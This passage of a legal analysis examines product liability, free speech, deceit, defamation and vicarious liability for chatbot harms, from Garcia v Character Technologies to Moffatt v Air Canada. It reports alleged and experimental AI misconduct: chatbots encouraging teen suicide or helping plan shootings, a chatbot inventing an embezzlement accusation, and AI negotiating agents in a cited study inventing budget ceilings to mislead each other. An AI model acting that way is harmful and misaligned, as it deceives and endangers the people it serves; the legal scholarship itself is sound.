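The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in *Garcia*. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character A.I., an app whose chatbots play fictional and real people. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he fell in love with a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he killed himself moments after exchanging messages with it. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway largely refused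 the defendants' request to dismiss the case, taking Garcia's allegations as true, as judges must at that stage.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Florida law did not settle whether it was a product, because the Restatement section the state follows gives only examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Conway found that courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. Earlier courts had refused to do so when people blamed a video game or *Dungeons & Dragons* for violence or suicide. Courts had split over online platforms, but a Florida trial court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when a claimant alleged that its design had distracted a driver.

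Garcia complained about the app's content, citing sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also complained about its design, alleging that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She therefore treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app".

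In alleging a defect, Garcia's complaint cited Google employees who had worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text. Garcia argued that the chatbot was not a person and that its design encouraged a boy to treat it as one. On that theory, the product is dangerous partly because users attribute more understanding to it than it consciously has.

Under Conway's distinction, the woman on warfarin should sue over the missing drug-interaction check rather than the statement "ibuprofen is safe," which is information. Goldman, a law professor, calls the distinction illusory in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. Goldman would not treat online services as products at all. The objection is weaker for an age check, which controls who can use the app whatever its characters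 say, than for the drug-interaction check, whose only purpose is to change the words of an answer.

An older case about a book, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), suggests a better way to draw the line. Two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court in California held that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. An app sold for checking drug interactions looks like a chart. A general chatbot is closer to the encyclopedia, although unlike an encyclopedia it answers a patient's question about her own medicines.

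### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. The Florida district court agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor assert the rights of young men who were not allowed to buy beer. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

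Conway reasoned that speech has to express something. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett compared two ways for a social media company to remove posts. If the company writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position, the algorithm carries out a human choice about what to express. If the company uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and relies on a language model to identify them, it is less clear that any human has made such a choice. Conway thought Character A.I.'s output looked more like the second case.

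The chatbot's lack of a mind therefore helped the person suing. Garcia had described the chatbots as "machines without sentience or cognition", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, and had argued that the company must show an intention behind their words. In a supporting brief, TLPC (2025), a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that a language model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose. The argument applies equally to Systems A and B, because the information about bleeding inside System A is not a human's intention to say anything.

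In her ruling, Conway said only that she was "not prepared to hold" that the outputs were speech at that stage. She also agreed with the defendants that the formal test for expressive intent applies to conduct, such as burning a flag, rather than to words. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by lawyers for Garcia, went further than the ruling when it announced that the outputs "are not protected speech" because they lack human intention.

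The main counter-argument is that the right belongs to listeners. Justice Antonin Scalia observed that the First Amendment refers to speech and does not mention speakers. If readers have a right to receive text, it shouldn't matter whether its producer had a mind. The free-speech organisation FIRE, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), criticised the order for overlooking the "full array of rights-holders" and for assuming that a model's output is not expressive. It feared that an early mistake about a new technology could last for decades. Precedent also supported the company. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes the many decisions dismissing claims that a book, song or game led someone to suicide or murder.

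Goldman thinks that strung-together words are obviously speech and that the real question is who is speaking. Companies have their own free-speech rights, so Goldman thinks the defendants gave up some of their best arguments by relying on users' rights. Goldman is also uneasy about celebrating a right to receive messages when the listener was allegedly addicted to them and harmed himself.

Listeners' rights seem a better basis for protecting chatbot output than any supposed intention of the machine, but they would not necessarily defeat the claim of the woman on warfarin. A doctor's advice also consists of words, and the First Amendment doesn't ordinarily prevent a patient from suing over bad advice. The woman asked a factual question about her own treatment and has little interest in receiving a false answer. Other users have a stronger interest, because heavy liability might lead companies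 to stop answering medical questions. A court could consider this when it compares the proposed alternative design with the original, since a chatbot that refuses every question about medicines is much less useful.

No appeals court resolved these questions in *Garcia*, and no jury decided whether the app was defective. Conway refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed "in principle" to settle this and other suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

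### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

The largest group of similar claims is in San Francisco. On 3 February 2026, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, which means that one judge manages the cases together while each keeps its own facts. Murphy also paused the cases until a judge was assigned to run them. The group has since grown. Lanier Law Firm, the firm of one of the lead lawyers, counts 19 suits in *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, and Bernard and Hendrix reported in October that lawyers expected four more to join.

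*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best known of them. Adam Raine, aged 16, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him instructions, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that their strict liability claim uses the consumer expectations test. They say that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. The Raines opposed coordination, but Murphy included their case.

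The claimants who asked for coordination allege design defects, missing warnings and inadequate safety testing. In their petition to the Superior Court of California, they criticise ChatGPT's lasting memory of intimate details, its humanlike expressions of empathy, its habit of agreeing with users and its efforts to prolong conversations. These targets make sense after *Garcia*, because claimants can describe them all as features of the app without relying on a particular sentence the chatbot wrote. The list would be less useful to the woman on warfarin, because her chatbot gave a single wrong answer that a less friendly chatbot could also have given.

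OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", which sets up the argument that Character Technologies lost, that its chatbot is a service and not a product. The National Law Review expects AI companies to also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from civil claims over content that other people provide. This defence looks weaker for a chatbot than for a social network, because the company's own model composes the answer. A company might still argue that the answer derives from other people's writing and the user's prompts.

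A more technical defence is that a claimant may not be able to say which part of the design should have been different if no line of code produced the bad answer. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses certain words over others. But the claimant doesn't need to explain the model's choice of words if a safeguard outside the model, such as the drug-interaction check, would have caught the error. Experts can test whether that check works. The defence is stronger against a claimant who says the company should have trained the model differently, since she would have to show that the other training would have worked.

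A related federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT's design contributed to his suicide, while a separate state suit concerns his mother's death. OpenAI asked the federal court to defer to the state proceedings, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Seeborg doubted that the state proceedings would resolve every issue. The decision allows the strict liability claim to continue but doesn't address whether ChatGPT is defective.

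### Software under European and English law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. The directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the company presented the product. A court must presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This would help a patient who cannot examine how System A or System B works.

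Even so, the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already decided a similar case under the old directive, *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes, and a reader was injured. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company would compare its chatbot's answer to the column, but the newspaper only carried words that a person had written, whereas the chatbot's software produced the dangerous answer itself. A patient could reasonably argue that the software had failed at its job.

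English law has not followed the EU. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for "goods", which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers usually have to be tangible. The Act's test would otherwise suit the warfarin case well, because it is based on the safety people generally are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the product was marketed. An English patient could use that test if the chatbot came inside a talking pill dispenser, but she would probably have to prove negligence if she read the same answer on a website, even though it would be just as dangerous.

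## Deciding claims that require knowledge or intent

A patient who can prove carelessness or a defect rarely needs to prove that anyone knew the answer was wrong, but she may still want to. In England, a defendant who deceived her cannot reduce the damages by arguing that she was careless to believe the lie. In the United States, proof of conscious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages on top of compensation. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove knowledge or recklessness. In all these cases, the court must decide whose state of mind counts.

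### Deceit and honest belief

The House of Lords defined the mental element of deceit in *Derry v Peek* (1889). A tramway company's directors told investors that it had the right to run its trams by steam. The company needed official consent, which the directors wrongly assumed they would get. An investor sued and lost, because the directors had honestly believed what they wrote. Deceit requires a false statement that the speaker knows to be false, does not believe, or makes recklessly, without caring whether it is true. The speaker must also intend the claimant to act on it. An honest belief is therefore a defence to deceit even if it is unreasonable, although it was no defence to negligence for the owner of the hayrick.

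The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applies this rule to AI unchanged. It says deceit requires intent or recklessness by the developer or the user. In the warfarin case, nobody at the company read the answer before the patient did, so nobody there believed or disbelieved it.

The patient might try to combine the chatbot's statement with knowledge held elsewhere in the company. English courts rejected a similar argument in *Armstrong v Strain* (1952). The owner of a bungalow knew about its defects, while his agent, who did not, assured the buyers that it was in good condition. The court refused to find fraud by combining the owner's knowledge with the agent's statement. American courts are sometimes more willing to combine knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a criminal case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let the jury add together what different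 employees knew. But all of that knowledge was held by people, so a court would have to go further to include information inside System A that no employee had ever seen.

A developer knows that some of its chatbot's answers are wrong. With the invented figures used earlier for the Hand formula, it could expect 200 wrong answers and ten bleeds a year, so some bleeding is close to certain. American tort law can treat knowledge that harm is nearly certain as intent, but the Restatement would limit this to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim or to someone in a small local group. Without that limit, every carmaker would be treated as intending the deaths that its cars are bound to cause.

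### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case about mistake in contract rather than deceit, Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted when no human had made the trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by algorithm. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of ten bitcoin for one ether in case the exchange had too few orders to price from. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine left the exchange short of orders, and the algorithm sold ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. It argued that the buyers were not bound because they had traded by mistake and B2C2 knew it.

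The majority looked at the programmer's knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such a price, and had set it to take advantage. He had not, so Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He concluded that such a trader would have recognised a serious error at once.

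The majority's approach suits a program whose steps somebody chose. B2C2's algorithm always gave the same output for the same input, and the trial judge compared such programs to a kitchen blender. He left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. Nobody at System A's developer chose the words "ibuprofen is safe" or wrote a rule for producing them, so if a court asks what the engineers knew about that answer when they trained the model, they can always reply "nothing". The majority's question is more useful in a more general form, such as whether the engineers knew that a setting they chose would suppress drug warnings.

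Lord Mance's test would lead to the opposite result. An honest pharmacist who saw the answer would immediately know it was wrong, so a court could treat both developers as knowing it too, regardless of what their systems contained.

### Actual malice in *Walters* and *Starbuck*

American defamation law is stricter about whose knowledge or intent counts. The leading case on chatbots began when a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). ChatGPT had made up the accusation. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false (Goldman, 2025,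 *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost without a trial in May 2025. The court gave three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, Walters had not proved fault, and he admitted he had suffered no loss.

On fault, OpenAI argued that nobody at the company knew of the output before Riehl saw it, much less suspected that it was false (filing quoted in Calvert, 2025, *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation*). Walters answered that OpenAI knew ChatGPT would sometimes invent things. The court held that this general knowledge proved neither negligence nor actual malice. It reasoned that if such knowledge proved negligence, a developer would be liable for every error, no matter how careful it had been. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to reduce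 such errors as industry-leading, and Walters offered no evidence to the contrary.

Calvert also quotes the law professor Nina Brown, who says that chatbots lack mental states and so cannot be reckless. A newspaper can be liable for what its reporter knew. If a chatbot's information counted in the same way, a claimant could win by showing that the model contained the truth. On Brown's view, the claimant must instead rely on the state of mind of people at the company.

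*Walters* is a weak guide to harder cases. Goldman observes that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim of this kind, nobody will ever win one. He also observes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. Tedone doubts that courts can keep assuming readers distrust chatbots as chatbots become more accurate.

Before the Delaware ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Calvert predicted one exception, that a public figure might win if the company's officials had learned of a specific falsehood and done nothing to stop its repetition. Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, alleges that this happened at Google. He complained about its chatbot in public posts in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 later statements, many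 of which falsely linked him to crimes. Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the claim on 24 July 2026.

Starbuck must eventually prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the people at Google responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. To survive dismissal in Delaware, he only had to show that he could possibly succeed. Adams thought it possible that the letters had identified the same falsehoods and had reached people who could have corrected them. In *Walters*, by contrast, the court had seen the evidence and found nothing to show that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output was probably false.

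Starbuck also relied on the AI's output. According to his complaint, Google's AI generated statements admitting to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him and to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system that he himself said routinely misrepresented the truth. Adams would not rule out, before any evidence, that the system could examine its own design and report on it accurately. That is defensible only as a rule for assessing complaints. A chatbot's description of its design comes from the same process that generated the false claims about crimes, and a user can often draw out a confession with leading questions. Even a true confession would matter only as evidence of what Google's engineers had intended.

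English law has no actual malice rule. A publisher can be liable without fault for a false statement that causes serious harm to someone's reputation. Tedone thinks such harm would be hard to show where the only reader did not believe the statement. The publisher's state of mind matters mainly for defences. The public interest defence, for example, requires the publisher to show that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. If nobody at the company knew about the statement, nobody held that belief. OpenAI could therefore lose this defence in England because of the same lack of knowledge that protected it in Georgia.

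### Known dangers and the Florida State University shooting

American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim if the therapist knows of such a danger, or should know of it by the standards of the profession (constructive knowledge). Someone else's knowledge of the danger is not enough to create this duty.

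A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow also disputes that the First Amendment protects the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A survivor filed a separate federal suit in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

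If the gunman's messages did reveal a plan, ChatGPT processed them and composed replies, but that does not settle whether OpenAI knew of the plan. A company ordinarily knows what its employees and other agents learn in the course of their work. *Operational Agency* explains that an AI system cannot be an agent in this sense because legal agency requires consent. On that view, a message that no human read is like security camera footage that nobody watched. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot, unlike a camera, adapts to what it receives. Still, a fluent reply does not prove that the model had identified a threat, and even if it had, nobody who could have called the police would have learned of it.

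The widow has a better argument from constructive knowledge, because companies can screen conversations automatically. OpenAI offers developers a tool that sorts text into categories of harmful content and gives each a confidence score. But an automatic flag falls well short of knowledge. To use invented figures, suppose that a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a week, ten of which come from people planning violence. A detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms a week, and fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. If courts treated each flag as knowledge of a danger, the company would have to report thousands of harmless people every week or pay staff to read their private conversations.

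The position changes once staff have looked at an account. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after killing two relatives at home. OpenAI had first flagged the attacker's conversations in June 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province alleges that staff considered the conversations dangerous and that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school have also sued, alleging that OpenAI knew of the plan and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). OpenAI denies the claims (Bond, *New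 lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

If the allegations about Tumbler Ridge are true, people at OpenAI had read what the user wrote, so the company cannot defend itself there as it does in Florida. The dispute would be about whether those people recognised a plan and whether the law required them to act, and what ChatGPT understood would be irrelevant.

The woman on warfarin is in a position like the one in Florida, because she told the chatbot about her medicine and nobody at the company knew. This would matter if she sought punitive damages in California, where she would have to show that an officer, director or managing agent of the company consciously disregarded the danger, and System A is none of these.

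### Inferring intent from what a system does

If courts require that a human knew about the particular answer, claims that require knowledge or intent will usually fail. Two proposals would let courts draw conclusions from how the system functions.

Gervais and Nay separate three questions. Status concerns whether an AI system is a legal person, and they think it should not be. Attribution concerns whether the law should treat the system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and which person or company should be held responsible for it. Governance concerns the choice between liability, regulation and insurance. A court can decide attribution without deciding status, as it already does when it convicts a corporation. Gervais and Nay propose that the court consider how far the system chose its own methods, whether it persisted towards a goal, whether its design encouraged people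 to trust it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was. The same conduct might then count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law.

Some of these factors fit the warfarin case better than others. A chatbot that gives health advice invites trust in a risky setting, but a single wrong answer shows no persistence. The difficulty of explaining the answer is an odd reason to call it intentional, and a better reason to relax the claimant's burden of proof.

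Their negotiation experiment offers stronger evidence of something like a lie. Two AI agents bargained over a software licence in 100 simulated sessions, one instructed to minimise cost and the other to maximise revenue. Nobody told them to mislead each other, but they invented budget ceilings and cited cost constraints that were not in their instructions. These false statements look deliberate because they served the goals the researchers had set. A company is generally bound by misrepresentations that a human agent makes within the agent's authority, and Gervais and Nay think the same logic applies to misrepresentations by an AI negotiator.

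Gervais and Nay also rely on wilful blindness, the doctrine that treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. Gervais and Nay suggest that a developer that refuses to stress-test its system in a high-risk field may be wilfully blind too. That seems right if the developer already suspects a particular problem, but a developer that never thought about blood thinners is careless rather than wilfully blind.

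*Operational Agency* uses features of the system as evidence of human fault. It matches one feature with each of three elements that claimants commonly have to prove:

| Feature of the system | Stands in for | Where a court would look | Question in the warfarin case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | Reward function, training examples | Did training favour reassuring answers over warnings? |
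| Prediction | Foresight | Training data, logged risk scores | Did a log mark the question as risky? |
| Safety design | Standard of care | Filters, adversarial testing, human oversight | Did the developer include a drug-interaction check? |

Goal-directedness is the most useful of these for deciding claims of deceit, because people choose a system's goals. On this approach, a reward function designed to get around copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. An instruction to "maximize user engagement at all costs" might show recklessness.

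*Operational Agency* is less convincing on prediction. It holds that a developer who trains a model on data about a known risk cannot plead ignorance of that risk. But a large model's training data describe almost every known danger, so the developer would have constructive knowledge of nearly all of them. The article leaves courts to work out the limits. This approach also could not distinguish System A from System B if both had trained on the same drug leaflets and only A had learned from them. Constructive knowledge does not satisfy the rules for deceit or actual malice either. It helps most in negligence claims, which the patient can often win without it.

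### Whether ascribed intent hides the people responsible

Attributing intent to a machine could obscure the responsibility of the people behind it. A developer might tell a jury that the chatbot chose to mislead a patient, much as an employer might blame a rogue employee. Jurors who accept that the system had intentions may find this excuse plausible.

Gervais and Nay reply that the excuse works better when the law treats AI behaviour as meaningless, because the developer, the deployer and the user can then each point to the system's autonomy, and nobody is held responsible. Attribution prevents this by assigning the conduct to a company. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), for instance, a federal appeals court treated the recommendations of TikTok's algorithm as TikTok's own expressive activity. They also argue that attribution does not amount to treating the system as a person, because it applies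 claim by claim, leaves responsibility with humans and gives the system no rights.

*Operational Agency* responds by distinguishing its legal fiction from corporate personhood. Corporate personhood is opaque because it puts a separate legal person between the victim and the shareholders. Operational agency is meant to be "permeable", so that a court looks through the system to the people who shaped it.

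These replies explain why a company should still pay, but they do less to prevent the opposite mistake of branding careless people as dishonest. A developer may have tried hard to stop its negotiating agent from inventing budget limits. If a court calls the result fraud, the developer faces punitive damages and a ruined reputation for something nobody there wanted. The victim could suffer too, since liability insurance often excludes deliberate wrongdoing. It is safer to use the system's functions as evidence of what people knew and wanted than as a substitute for their knowledge and intent. A Rhode Island bill would go further and have courts presume the required mental state.

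### Whether System A lied

System A told the patient that ibuprofen is safe, although it contained information that contradicted this. A pharmacist who learned about the interaction years ago could forget it at the counter and say the same thing. She still has the knowledge, in the sense that a differently worded question would bring it to mind, but her answer is a mistake, not a lie. Lying also requires an aim to mislead. Functional understanding of the danger is therefore not enough to make System A's answer a lie, even if machines can lie.

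On Searle's view, System A cannot lie at all. An observer who follows Dennett would look for a pattern in its answers. If System A gave correct warnings except when a warning seemed likely to make the user close the app, "lie" would describe its behavior well. One wrong answer about a sore back looks more like a lapse. Researchers might learn more by checking whether the information about bleeding was active inside the model when it answered.

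For the law of deceit, it matters more whose lie it was. If nobody at the company knew that System A withheld warnings, there was no deceit, even if the observer is right to call the answer a lie. If engineers trained it to leave out warnings because warnings put users off, the lie is the company's, and the chatbot only delivers it, like a recorded message. If testers saw the chatbot approve dangerous combinations and managers released it anyway while advertising dependable medical answers, the company's lie is the advertisement. The patient then has to show that she relied on it.

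If a pharmacist reads out the chatbot's answer and believes it, they are being honest, even if they are careless. But if they doubt the answer and present it as certain, they may be reckless enough for a claim of deceit.

System B had no information that contradicted its answer, so it did not lie in any of these senses, but its developer might have. In American law, a person can commit fraud by implying that they have a basis for a statement when they know they do not. If the developer knows that System B has no reliable information about blood thinners, but advertises that the system checks users' medicines for interactions, the patient may have a good claim in deceit. She would have no such claim against System A's developer if nobody there knew about the missing warnings.

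## Deciding whether a company answers for its AI as for an employee

The woman on warfarin may have no claim if the company behind the chatbot took reasonable care, the chatbot's design passes the risk-utility test, and nobody at the company lied. But she would have one if a careless nurse on the company's telephone line had given her the same answer. Employers are vicariously liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, according to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*. American lawyers call this respondeat superior.

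### Non-delegable duties in English law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce does not extend vicarious liability to chatbots, because an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot commit a tort for which someone else could be liable. Whittaker explains that an employer is still liable for a human employee who acts wrongfully while using AI. If a pharmacist carelessly reads out a chatbot's wrong answer, the pharmacy chain that employs her is liable. But if the chain puts the same chatbot on its website for patients to use, there is no careless employee for whom it could be vicariously liable.

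The Taskforce's final statement partly fills this gap with non-delegable duties, a topic missing from the January draft. A person who owes such a duty can give the work to someone else but stays responsible for it. Mandagere lists the Taskforce's examples: an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, a hospital's duty in treating patients, and the duty of anyone whose work on a highway endangers its users. If a National Health Service trust buys a diagnostic tool that fails, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it has undertaken to provide. According to Mishcon de Reya, the party that owes the duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

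That conclusion goes a little beyond the leading case, *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013). A girl suffered brain damage during a school swimming lesson run by an independent contractor, and the UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty. But Lord Sumption's conditions for liability included negligence by the contractor in the very task the authority had delegated. An AI tool cannot be negligent in law, so a court that applied this condition strictly would have to find carelessness by a person, perhaps at the developer. The Taskforce's view is easier to defend if the court compares the tool's performance with the care a competent human would have taken.

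Non-delegable duties would help a hospital patient if a chatbot on the ward told her that ibuprofen was safe. They probably would not help the woman at home, because the developer of a general chatbot has not taken charge of her care. Hospitals may also find these duties expensive. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes how a hospital could recover its money from the developer, through either an indemnity in the purchase contract or a claim under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The Act applies only if the developer is also liable to the patient. If the developer was careful, a hospital without an indemnity bears the whole loss.

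### Comparing a chatbot with a tool or an employee

In American law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Kleinberger (2011), an agency law textbook, likewise states that machines and programs cannot be agents, even when they act as intermediaries.

Treating a program as an instrument works well in contract law. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, cites a 1972 decision in which an American court held an insurance company to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. The approach protects victims less in negligence law. A carpenter whose hammer loses its head is liable only if he was careless in choosing, checking or using it. If a chatbot is treated like a hammer, a careful company owes nothing to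 a patient the chatbot harms, though it would owe full compensation if a careless nurse it employed had caused the same harm.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, would instead treat the AI system as an employee, arguing that a company that entrusts risky work to a subordinate should in fairness pay for the resulting harm. The company is also better able to insure against that harm, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to choose, train and monitor its subordinates carefully. Respondeat superior also lets victims recover damages when an employee cannot pay, which is a stronger reason to apply it to a chatbot than to a nurse, because a chatbot has no money.

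An employer is not liable for harm an employee causes on a "frolic", such as when a delivery driver takes the van to visit a friend in another town. Lior thinks AI systems have no frolics, because people create them only to carry out tasks, so the company answers for everything they do. Yao (2026) disagrees in *Acting with AI*, and compares a companion chatbot that drifts towards encouraging self-harm, without being told to, to an employee on a frolic. Yao would also apply strict product liability in that case. Excusing a user whose AI agent does something the user never authorised seems fair. But the comparison is a poor excuse for the developer, because it was the developer's product that drifted, and the victim could not sue the AI system as they could sue the driver. The disagreement does not matter in the warfarin case, because answering questions is the chatbot's job.

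The employer can be hard to identify. Lior would choose whoever can most influence the system through monitoring, supervision and guidance. Early in a system's life this is often the developer, and later it may be the operator. If several companies qualify, the victim could recover the full amount from any of them. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, thinks existing agency law cannot handle the "shadow principals" of AI agents, but would adapt it rather than abandon it.

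Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reject applying agency law directly to AI agents, arguing that software doesn't respond to incentives and penalties as human agents do. They would instead use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. For example, an AI agent usually buys things through an interface that the seller's computers control, and that interface can limit what the agent does. They also want developers to train AI agents to show the loyalty that human agents owe. These are sensible ways to prevent unauthorised purchases, but they do less to prevent wrong answers, because a chatbot doesn't need permission to say that ibuprofen is safe. They also don't settle who pays when prevention fails.

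Lior's analogy also leaves out how a court would decide when a chatbot has done something wrong. A court would need a way to do this because employers are liable only for an employee's torts, not for every injury the employee causes. O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, comparing this to the invention of corporate personhood. An AI agent could then breach a duty of its own. A legislature could instead leave the system's legal status unchanged and have courts compare its conduct with a human's, as a Rhode Island bill would have done.

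### The owner's knowledge in animal cases

The law already makes people pay for harm done by creatures that have no legal duties. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) sets out the common law rules. The owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for harm caused by a dangerous trait of its kind, such as a tiger's tendency to attack. The owner of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that this particular animal had a dangerous trait unusual for its kind. Lawyers sometimes say that every dog gets "one free bite", because the first bite gives the owner reason to know that the dog is dangerous.

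Under both rules, the court does not need to know what the animal understood. The owner owes the same damages whether the dog bit in confusion or on purpose. If courts applied these rules to AI, they would likewise ignore the information inside System A and consider only what the company knew.

Lior rejects the animal analogy. She thinks it is arbitrary to label an AI system wild or domestic, and that the choice adds nothing because both labels usually lead to strict liability. But the choice matters more than she allows. Occasional wrong answers, like the one in the warfarin case, are characteristic of chatbots in general. If chatbots are treated as wild, like tigers, the developer is strictly liable for such errors, but if they are treated as domestic, like dogs, it is strictly liable only when its chatbot is unusually unreliable and it has reason to know this. A developer whose chatbot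 is no worse than its competitors could therefore see it give hundreds of wrong answers without becoming strictly liable.

Lior's other objection is that animals have needs and desires of their own, whereas people create AI systems for human purposes. This is a good reason to be stricter with AI developers than with dog owners. A breeder can influence a puppy's temperament, but a developer chooses what a chatbot learns from, tests it before release and can change it afterwards.

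### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known decision about a company's responsibility for its chatbot came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot suggested that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Employees later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this. Moffatt claimed $880, what Moffatt said was the difference between the regular and bereavement fares.

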